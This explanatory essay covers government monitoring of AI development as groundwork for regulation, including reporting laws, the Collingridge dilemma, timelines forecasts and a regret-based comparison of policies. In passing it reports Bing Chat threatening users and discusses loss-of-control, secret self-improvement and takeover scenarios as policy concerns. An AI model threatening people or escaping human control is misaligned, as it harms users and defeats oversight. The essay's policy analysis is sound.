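# Government monitoring of AI development as groundwork for later regulation

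## What government monitoring of AI is and where the idea came from

Government monitoring of AI development means tracking what AI systems can do, how much computing power companies use to build them, and where people apply them. States routinely do this in other fields. Statistical offices combine thousands of prices into one inflation figure, and health ministries tracked daily case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. For AI, governments in 2021 mostly convened experts from time to time, which *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) called too ad hoc and too slow. Jess Whittlestone then worked at a University of Cambridge center that studies existential risk, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI company that such monitoring would cover. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI, hoping that a state already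 monitoring the industry will regulate it sooner and better when it has to.

### Visibility, measurement and monitoring

Visibility is what a government knows about AI capabilities, computing power and use, whether from its own tests or from what others tell it. Governments increase it through measurement, which Whittlestone and Clark define as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. A test can be worth running even if a surprising result leaves officials less sure than before, as long as it was expected to reduce their uncertainty on average across all its possible results. Rough estimates also count as measurement. For example, an official might start with no idea how many hospitals read scans with AI and learn that the share is between a tenth and a third.

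Monitoring repeats the measurement over time to track change. Face recognition shows how this differs from a periodic audit. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant gaps between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark count both as periodic audits, but they wanted a continuous stream of results, because companies keep retraining the systems they sell, which makes old results outdated. A government with several streams can also compare them. If AI tools for attacking computer networks improve much faster than tools for defending them, the government may want to fund defense.

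### Frontier models and training compute

Most of the laws that now require companies to report on AI concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarizing a contract and answering questions about chemistry.

A developer makes such a model by training it, which means running enormous amounts of data through it while a program adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until the outputs improve. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) California's frontier AI law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in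 full, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need a little under four months. The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk".

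The main reason to count operations, when the worry is about what a model can do, is that a developer knows the count early. It has to budget for the chips before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The count is only a stand-in for capability, but it is a number that a legislature can write into a statute.

### What the developer still gets to decide

People often confuse monitoring with other things a government might do to an AI company. The example of an invented developer, Larkfield, helps to distinguish them.

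Suppose a government institute buys an ordinary subscription to Larkfield's model and tests how well it finds flaws in software. This is measurement, and it becomes monitoring when the institute repeats the test on every new release. Larkfield doesn't have to do anything. Reporting gives information to the state and perhaps to nobody else. For example, a law might require Larkfield to tell an agency when something goes badly wrong with a model. California exempts such reports from its public records act. Disclosure gives information to the public, including journalists and rivals. A disclosure law requires Larkfield to post on its website how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models. Registration puts Larkfield on an official list, with an address and a contact person.

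Under all of these duties, Larkfield can still release its next model, however alarming the reports are. Under a licensing law, it must first get approval from an authority, which can refuse. Under a binding safety standard, Larkfield doesn't need permission, but it must meet legal requirements, for instance on how well it protects its model's weights from theft, and a regulator can punish it for falling short.

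Real statutes blur the line between disclosure and regulation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file. The requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. California's law requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish, so disclosure there works partly as a binding rule. But each developer writes its own framework and can limit its obligations by promising little. A California State Assembly committee observed that an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards and only made developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

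### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for monitoring AI early rests on a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but cannot yet tell which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so any change is slow and expensive.

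Whittlestone and Clark cite Collingridge for the claim that traditional governance cannot keep up with fast-moving technology. Their examples support it, since private firms spread face recognition widely, and video forgery tools improved, before governments had worked out what to do about either. Monitoring is an attempt to learn about a technology's effects while it is still easy to steer. They thought this feasible because the AI technologies then affecting society had spent well over a decade in published research. They also pointed to scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data. Scaling laws are weaker evidence than they appear, because they predict a model's average error much better than they predict which new abilities will come with it. Monitoring also does not by itself solve the other half of the dilemma, because a government can learn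 of a harm in good time and still face an industry that has grown too important to redirect.

### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both the AI systems already on sale and the research that leads to the next ones. For systems on sale, governments would measure whether they show bias, whether they keep working in unfamiliar conditions, and how many of them each sector uses. To track research, officials could count papers, follow scores on public tests and estimate training compute from published figures. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments could have seen from steady progress on image recognition tests that face recognition was nearing commercial use, in time to audit it first. Data on inputs such as computing power might give an even earlier warning than test scores.

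The proposal was broader and gentler than its later reputation in AI safety might suggest. Much of it is about promoting AI by finding a country's research strengths, steering grants, publishing rankings of the fairest systems, and perhaps creating an AI counterpart to the Energy Star label for efficient appliances.

They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each meant to answer a question some department already had. A government worried about jobs could track where AI takes on particular economic tasks. One that knew little about AI's harms could keep a national record of cases, and one unsure whom it would have to regulate could track who holds the talent, data and computing power. Even more modest pilots could check which groups of people common AI datasets leave out, or run competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems. They tied the pilots to existing demands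 because they thought a government was otherwise likely to set up a measurement body that produced numbers no policymaker needed.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen without monitoring:

- Private interests would exploit the gap to deploy technology that harms third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The gap between what companies know and what governments know would widen, deployments would take policymakers by surprise, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow.
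- Others would fill the gap, most likely companies paying for measurement schemes that suit narrow commercial interests.

These predictions give no numbers and no dates beyond "the coming years", so judging them is partly subjective. The middle one has held up best, at least in its first half. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that labs had until recently published such details. They also called the official reaction to ChatGPT hasty and panicked. However, Whittlestone was judging her own forecast there, and their evidence was the reactions of privacy regulators and education officials, which doesn't show that bad laws were passed.

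### From a customer's view to a regulator's

Later proposals dropped a limit that Whittlestone and Clark set in a footnote to their 2021 paper. They wrote that governments would analyze what is commercially available and would not seek more information from companies than a standard customer could expect, though they allowed that security work might involve companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats.

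By 2023 that limit no longer suited AI monitoring, because a government can buy and test a face recognition system but cannot buy a model that is still in training. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for the UK government by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from the 2021 paper but proposed much more. It called for mandatory disclosure by companies, for example on compute, and voluntary or statutory sharing of commercially sensitive information. It also recommended that the government ask frontier labs to tell it when they begin large training runs. It argued that GPT-4 had shown that the companies making the most advanced systems decide what the public learns about them.

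Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published the same year, described how the sharing might work. Labs would send the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" and update it at several stages, ideally a month before training, during training, a month before release, and after release. It would list the tests the lab had run, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack or weapon design, along with the compute used and the type, number, and location of the chips. The work would need one policy manager and two experts. Three leading labs had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought access alone was not enough, because officials lacked the skill to run some of the tests themselves and a finished model arrives too late for much planning.

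Their pilot was voluntary. They warned that compulsion might reduce the amount and quality of what labs shared, and that even a voluntary scheme might discourage labs from running tests whose results they would rather not have. Two years later, California's legislature made reporting mandatory. It found that the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Large developers there must now send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

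More recent proposals go further. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles so that governments know when to restrain AI development, an aim the 2021 paper does not mention.

### The laws so far

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, the year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, describes as the first US state AI law to require independent auditors.

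All three state laws center on the "critical safety incident", a defined class of serious events, such as a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone. They place their heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The approach also has support outside the AI safety community. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

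In Europe, the duty to notify comes from the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 52*, 2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models a year after they began to apply (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). China's filing system is older than any of these and began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online.

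| Regime | Who must tell whom what | Since when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will, and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; large ones also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of internal risk assessments | January 1, 2026 | AGORA |
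| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services; large ones also publish a framework and file a statement of identity and ownership | Starts January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state emergency agency and the attorney general; large ones also file a yearly statement, publish a framework and hire an outside auditor | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
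| China's algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation algorithms able to sway public opinion file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China | March 1, 2022 | The administration's provisions on recommendation algorithms |

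## The argument for monitoring first, premise by premise

Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to speed up regulation, and also to let governments step in earlier by gentler means. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers know far more about frontier models than the state does.
2. If a state writes rules without that knowledge, the rules will probably miss the real dangers or hit the wrong targets.
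3. A state can get the knowledge before it passes any binding rules.
4. A state that has the knowledge needs less time to respond when a new risk appears.

The conclusion is that states should build the capacity to monitor AI development now. Each premise is plausible, but the last has the least evidence. If it is false, the argument fails, because a government can be well informed and still act just as slowly.

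### Developers know far more than the state

A developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored major developers in 2024 on how much they tell the public. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for steps to reduce risks, and 15% for what happens once people use the models. The index covers only public information, so a government with good contacts might know more than these scores suggest.

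The gap is widest for models that companies use in-house. When a model goes on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that none of this happens with an internal model, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Yet the leading companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell.

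Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that even AI developers are still learning what their systems can do, which would make the risk assessments a government collects from them mostly guesses. Howell borrows a distinction from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both assume that developers have a clear idea of the risks. Howell counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU text and found that it mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense.

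Howell is right that developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and Bengio and colleagues agree. But the premise only compares what developers know with what the state knows, and a developer surprised by its model is still the first to be able to explain what happened. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, and users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Only Microsoft could reconstruct the technical and management decisions behind this behavior. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft never published a report.

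Howell's objection does affect what a state should ask for. A risk assessment that a company files once, before release, is less useful than it looks. Repeated tests and prompt reports of unexpected events are more useful.

### Rules written in ignorance miss or misfire

Early drafts of the EU's AI Act didn't address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of regulators caught off guard. The example is fairly mild, since the final Act does cover such models. Compute thresholds may be a more lasting mistake. Developers have learned to improve a model's answers by letting it do more computing when it answers, and a law that counts only training operations doesn't cover this.

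Policymakers who notice such problems face what several of these works call the evidence dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it in connection with California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that a government acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. The first International AI Safety Report, in the passage that the California Report quotes, warned only that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The newer wording describes a worse problem, because a legislature can easily repeal a useless rule, but an entrenched one keeps doing damage. This makes acting too early hard to undo, as well as acting too late.

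Someone who favors precaution would say that none of this is a reason to hold back. Bommasani and colleagues count prediction and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm, since people don't need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause enormous harm. A lack of observed harm can also mislead. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

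Casper and colleagues themselves give the best answer. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because process rules produce the missing understanding. Mistakes in process rules also do less harm. If a legislature sets a compute threshold badly in a registration law, some companies fill in unnecessary forms, whereas the same mistake in a law that forbids releasing models deprives the public of useful products.

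The premise holds for rules that would do a lot of damage if they were wrong. It is much weaker for a rule such as a duty to protect model weights from theft, which makes sense under many views of what the model can do. The case for monitoring first therefore does not rule out adopting some rules now, and how long a state can safely wait to adopt the others depends partly on how soon dangerous models arrive.

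### Getting the knowledge before the rules

For the most advanced models, governments need information that companies keep private and have ordinary reasons not to volunteer. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns businesses about putting dangers in writing. An engineer may mean to help by emailing a supervisor about a possible design flaw, but the email can later sway a jury against the company. Companies that disclose voluntarily can also publish favorable results and leave out the rest.

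As stated, the premise is false for much of the most important information. It can be defended if it claims only that a state can require developers to *report* before it decides what they may build or release. Other industries already work somewhat like this. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products so they can assess the likely effects on consumers and markets.

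Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this sort, including registering models, reporting internal risk assessments, documenting computing power and protecting whistleblowers. None of them requires a legislature to decide in advance which AI risk is real. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, before the American state laws on frontier models had passed, the EU had adopted at least part of 14 measures and the UK had adopted one, its AI Security Institute. Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be light, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments.

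Even people who want strong evidence before strict rules tend to accept reporting. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should hold "highly committal" AI policy to a high evidentiary standard, but their article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues, who criticized the article at length, objected on this point that it gave regulators no particular role. Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California Report, which recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence.

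The drawback of the weaker premise is that a government can test products on its own initiative but needs a legislature to make companies report. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Legislators also need to know what to require. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds it still unclear which specific facts companies should report about the models they use in-house, even though California, New York and the EU all expect some such reporting to regulators.

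### What the California Report takes from history

Governor Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, and it appeared in June 2025. It doesn't argue for or against any bill. Much of its case for transparency rests on comparisons with moments in the history of older technologies when regulation could have changed the outcome.

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their example of a missed chance. A 1976 article in a computing journal counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were very difficult to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers made no structural reforms, and the security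 flaws remained as the internet became a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices persist and that the chance to correct them doesn't last forever.

Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Energy companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have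 given policymakers what they needed to act. They therefore propose "trust but verify" for AI, which means using developers' expertise while having outsiders check their claims.

Tobacco and oil are strong evidence that companies can know far more than they admit, but weaker evidence that knowledge speeds up regulation, since scientists had published the main findings on smoking about a decade before the warning label. The internet case is evidence against the second claim, because policymakers didn't fix the weaknesses even after a published article, and later the newspapers, had described them. Even seat belts, one of the report's success stories, became compulsory equipment in new American cars only in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern version.

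The choice of cases also biases the argument, because every danger in them turned out to be real. The report doesn't examine a feared danger that never materialized, which would help show the harm hasty rules can do. The report does say that it isn't accusing AI companies of sharing the tobacco and oil companies' motives.

### How much time the knowledge saves

Legal scholars call the law's structural inability to keep up with technology the "pacing problem", as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains. Regulatory lag measures this problem as the time between the appearance of a risk and the enforcement of a rule on it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other physical machines, distinguishes an observational lag, an institutional lag, and a third lag concerning how the effects fall on different people. It proposes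 measuring how long reports take to arrive and how long institutions take to respond. Monitoring clearly shortens the wait for reports. Whether it also makes institutions respond faster depends on what they do during the time they take to respond.

The table illustrates this with a simple sum, using invented numbers. Suppose a new danger appears, and a government has to notice it, find out which firms a rule should cover, get the legal authority to act, draft the rule, and hire and train people to enforce it. "Full groundwork" means that the government already tests models, has a list of developers and employs some trained officials. A statute has also already given an agency delegated power, which is authority to make or change binding rules without a new statute.

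| Step (months, illustrative) | No groundwork | Full groundwork | Groundwork without delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the risk | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding the covered firms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting legal authority | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Drafting the rule | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Staffing | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Total, one step after another | 54 | 13 | 31 |
| Total, if all steps after detection run at once | 24 | 10 | 19 |

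If the steps happen in sequence, full groundwork cuts the total time from four and a half years to 13 months. Without the delegated power, the total is 31 months, and the government spends 18 of them waiting for the legislature. Visibility alone therefore does not shorten the wait for legislation, which is the longest step.

Eighteen months is probably optimistic for a contested law. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal AI documents and found several enacted measures that took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, the longest taking 664 days. But the 664-day measure concerned a research fellowship program at the National Weather Service, and another, which took 445 days, dealt with AI training for procurement staff. Neither threatens a powerful industry, and the figures exclude bills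 that never passed. Bengio and colleagues say major legislation typically takes years.

Real governments also overlap the steps. If everything after detection runs at once, only the longest of those steps adds to the total, and the totals fall to 24, 10 and 19 months. Groundwork without delegated power then saves 5 months instead of 23, all from noticing the danger sooner. The list of firms and the trained staff save nothing, because the government could have prepared both while the legislature debated. A more realistic case may lie in between, since an agency often can't do much drafting before it knows what powers it will have. If drafting waits for the statute and the other steps overlap, the totals are 36, 10 and 28 months.

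Suppose that after a disaster, a frightened legislature grants authority in 3 months instead of 18. If the steps happen in sequence, a government with no groundwork then needs 39 months, and one that has everything except delegated power needs 16. Most of the delay comes from things the government could have prepared, and already having the delegated power would save only 3 more months. Visibility without legal power is therefore most useful to a government that expects to get its law in a rush, although that is also when it is most likely to write a bad law.

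### When politics causes the delay

The sum treats the wait for legal authority as fixed, but its length depends largely on politics. Bengio and colleagues warn that bad incentives and coordination problems persist even when evidence is available. A company that would lose money under a rule will still oppose it after the evidence comes in, and may ask for more evidence to delay it. Reporting can even give the company new material to use against the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to federal agencies, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over decisions. An agency that receives thousands of pages from each developer could take longer to draft a rule than one that receives none.

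Still, who holds the information also affects the politics. Tobacco companies could spread doubt more easily while their own results were secret. Casper and colleagues also answer the complaint that reporting duties are a slippery slope towards stricter rules and lawsuits. They accept that stricter rules might follow, but say this would be because policymakers found the information persuasive. People who oppose reporting on these grounds seem to agree that knowledge makes regulation more likely, but don't want the regulation.

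This partly supports the claim that knowledge saves time. Knowledge shortens the steps that officials control, and it may shorten the legislature's step by changing minds, though the historical cases suggest that this can take a decade. A government that wants to move fast should therefore try to get delegated power in the same statute that creates the reporting duty, while it has the legislature's attention. Kolt and colleagues come close to this when they say that a government body receiving developers' reports needs, among other things, secure systems, technical skill, independence and the legal authority to act on the reports.

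## Whether monitoring is a safe choice when AI timelines are uncertain

How long a government can safely study AI before regulating it depends on how soon AI becomes transformative, meaning roughly that it changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of that date, which AI researchers call timelines, range from 2027 to many decades away. People at both ends of that range want governments to monitor AI. Monitoring is safer than doing nothing, but it is much less clear whether it is safer than passing binding rules now.

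### Forecasts in late 2026

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year Patel, a podcast host, would have said this was at least most of a decade away. One reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high school competition problems, and two years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks the kind of tireless search that works in mathematics also works in AI research.

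Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted two forecasters who disagree about this. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly over whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up AI research for long. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that they can.

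Other forecasts are earlier or later. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gives a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in the survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey predates most of the progress that persuaded Patel, and the wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

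The forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI could replace an AI company's whole research staff before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought this would probably happen in 2027, mostly because the independent evaluator METR had found that research was speeding up (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Under their model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. A government that fitted its AI policy to this group's forecasts would have had to rewrite it at least twice in a year.

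### Why people with opposite timelines both want monitoring

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and two colleagues wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The five agree that developers should have to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that governments should build the expertise to track what AI can do and where it spreads. They also want governments to watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one would lead to superintelligence.

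Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view by sorting policies according to how much they depend on timelines. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if transformative AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is far off. Technical expertise and the capacity to test models and track trends are useful either way. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making, a planning method built on this idea, in which planners look for actions that work across many possible futures. Otherwise they may be unable to act because they can't agree on a forecast, or may adopt a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

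People with short timelines want tracking early because some of the things they fear are irreversible. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026 by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI later if they decided they had to. Barnett considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments could enforce this because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch far more hardware, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

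Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and considers five of them, including better algorithms, almost impossible to reverse. Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low estimate, or in under seven months at the high one. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips and capabilities before AI can automate AI research, because limits on what human researchers may work on would do little after that.

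According to the paper, its measures would impose relatively little burden today. That's fair for reporting duties, but the measures also include limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, which goes beyond monitoring. Barnett also thinks nobody can recognize the point of no return in advance, which is a bigger problem. If he's right, governments can't rely on monitoring to know when to stop, and this is at least as much a reason to restrict AI now as to track it.

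People who expect AI timelines of decades worry more about bad rules. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favor big companies over startups, barriers to open-source development, limits that cripple defensive uses of AI, and research that never happens, which nobody can count. A government with decades to spare can watch what AI does and write rules to fit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds scenarios where people lose control of AI only weakly plausible, but still describes a better understanding of them as a regulatory safeguard.

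### A worked example

Suppose a government can pass binding rules now, monitor first and regulate later if necessary, or wait and do neither. Suppose also that dangerous AI either arrives before 2029 (the fast world) or takes decades (the slow world). The losses in the table are invented, and each combines the harm from AI with the harm from bad or needless rules.

| Choice | Loss, fast world | Loss, slow world | Regret, fast world | Regret, slow world | Largest regret |
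|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules now | 30 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Monitor first | 50 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait | 90 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 60 |

Monitoring is better than waiting whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Even if AI develops slowly, it will do some harm, and a government that has measured the harm will respond better. A government can therefore choose monitoring over waiting without forecasting how fast AI will develop, which is why Kokotajlo and Narayanan can agree on it despite their different forecasts.

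Binding rules are a harder comparison, because they do better in the fast world and worse in the slow one. One way to compare them with monitoring is by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that world:

regret = loss from the choice − smallest loss available in the same world

A low-regret choice has a small regret whichever world comes about. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage presented in 1951, picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest:

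minimax regret choice = the choice with the lowest max(regret in fast world, regret in slow world)

Monitoring has the lowest figure here, at 20, compared with 25 for rules now and 60 for waiting. Its margin over rules is small, and "low" is relative, since a loss of 50 in the fast world is two-thirds more than a loss of 30.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which is attractive when forecasts change every few months. This is also its weakness, because it recommends monitoring whether the chance of the fast world is 1% or 99%. A government that is willing to put a probability *p* on the fast world can compare expected losses instead:

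expected loss = *p* × loss in fast world + (1 − *p*) × loss in slow world

The expected loss is 40 − 10*p* for adopting rules now and 15 + 35*p* for monitoring. The two are equal when *p* is 25/45, or about 56%. Above that, adopting rules now has the lower expected loss. At 80%, for example, its expected loss is 32, compared with 43 for monitoring. A government that cared only about the worst outcome would adopt rules now at any probability, since the worst loss is 40 with rules now and 50 with monitoring.

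With these losses, monitoring is the better choice by a wide margin at Erdil's 10–20%. Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" could fall on either side of the threshold, but in November 2026 he joined Lifland and other colleagues in calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They hadn't turned against monitoring since the joint essay a year earlier, but they had come to think the fast world likely, and monitoring alone is too little if that world is likely enough.

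### What it is worth to learn and to keep options open

The value of information is how much a government's expected loss falls if it learns something before it chooses. For a perfect forecast of which world is coming:

value of information = lowest expected loss without the forecast − expected loss with it

If the two worlds are equally likely, a government without a forecast does best to monitor, with an expected loss of 32.5. With a forecast, it would pass rules in the fast world and monitor in the slow one, which lowers the expected loss by 10, to 22.5. A forecast helps most when the government is close to undecided. If the fast world is 90% likely, the forecast lowers the expected loss by only 2.5, because the government would usually pass rules anyway.

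Information from monitoring also has to arrive in time. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that some of the answers will come too late. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That may be too pessimistic, but information has no value once nobody can use it.

Option value is what a government gains from still being able to change course:

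option value = expected loss if the government can't change course − expected loss if it can

Suppose a government monitors AI but can't act on what it finds. Even if the monitoring is free, the government loses as much as one that waits, 90 in the fast world and 20 in the slow one. At even odds its expected loss is 55, compared with 32.5 if it could act, so the option value is 22.5. In this example, monitoring is better than waiting only if the government can act on the results.

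### Where the example could go wrong

A legislature that has just passed a monitoring law may feel it has dealt with AI, leaving less political attention for binding rules. Barnett expects restraint to become harder politically as society comes to depend on AI and AI companies gain influence. Reports made under the law might instead win support for stricter rules, so it isn't clear whether monitoring makes binding rules more or less likely.

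Officials may also ignore what they learn. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. This is imperfect evidence that officials would ignore a warning, because passing an exam isn't dangerous, but it's a reason to decide in advance how to respond to one. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but they caution against triggers that automatically set off a response, so officials could reassess and still do nothing.

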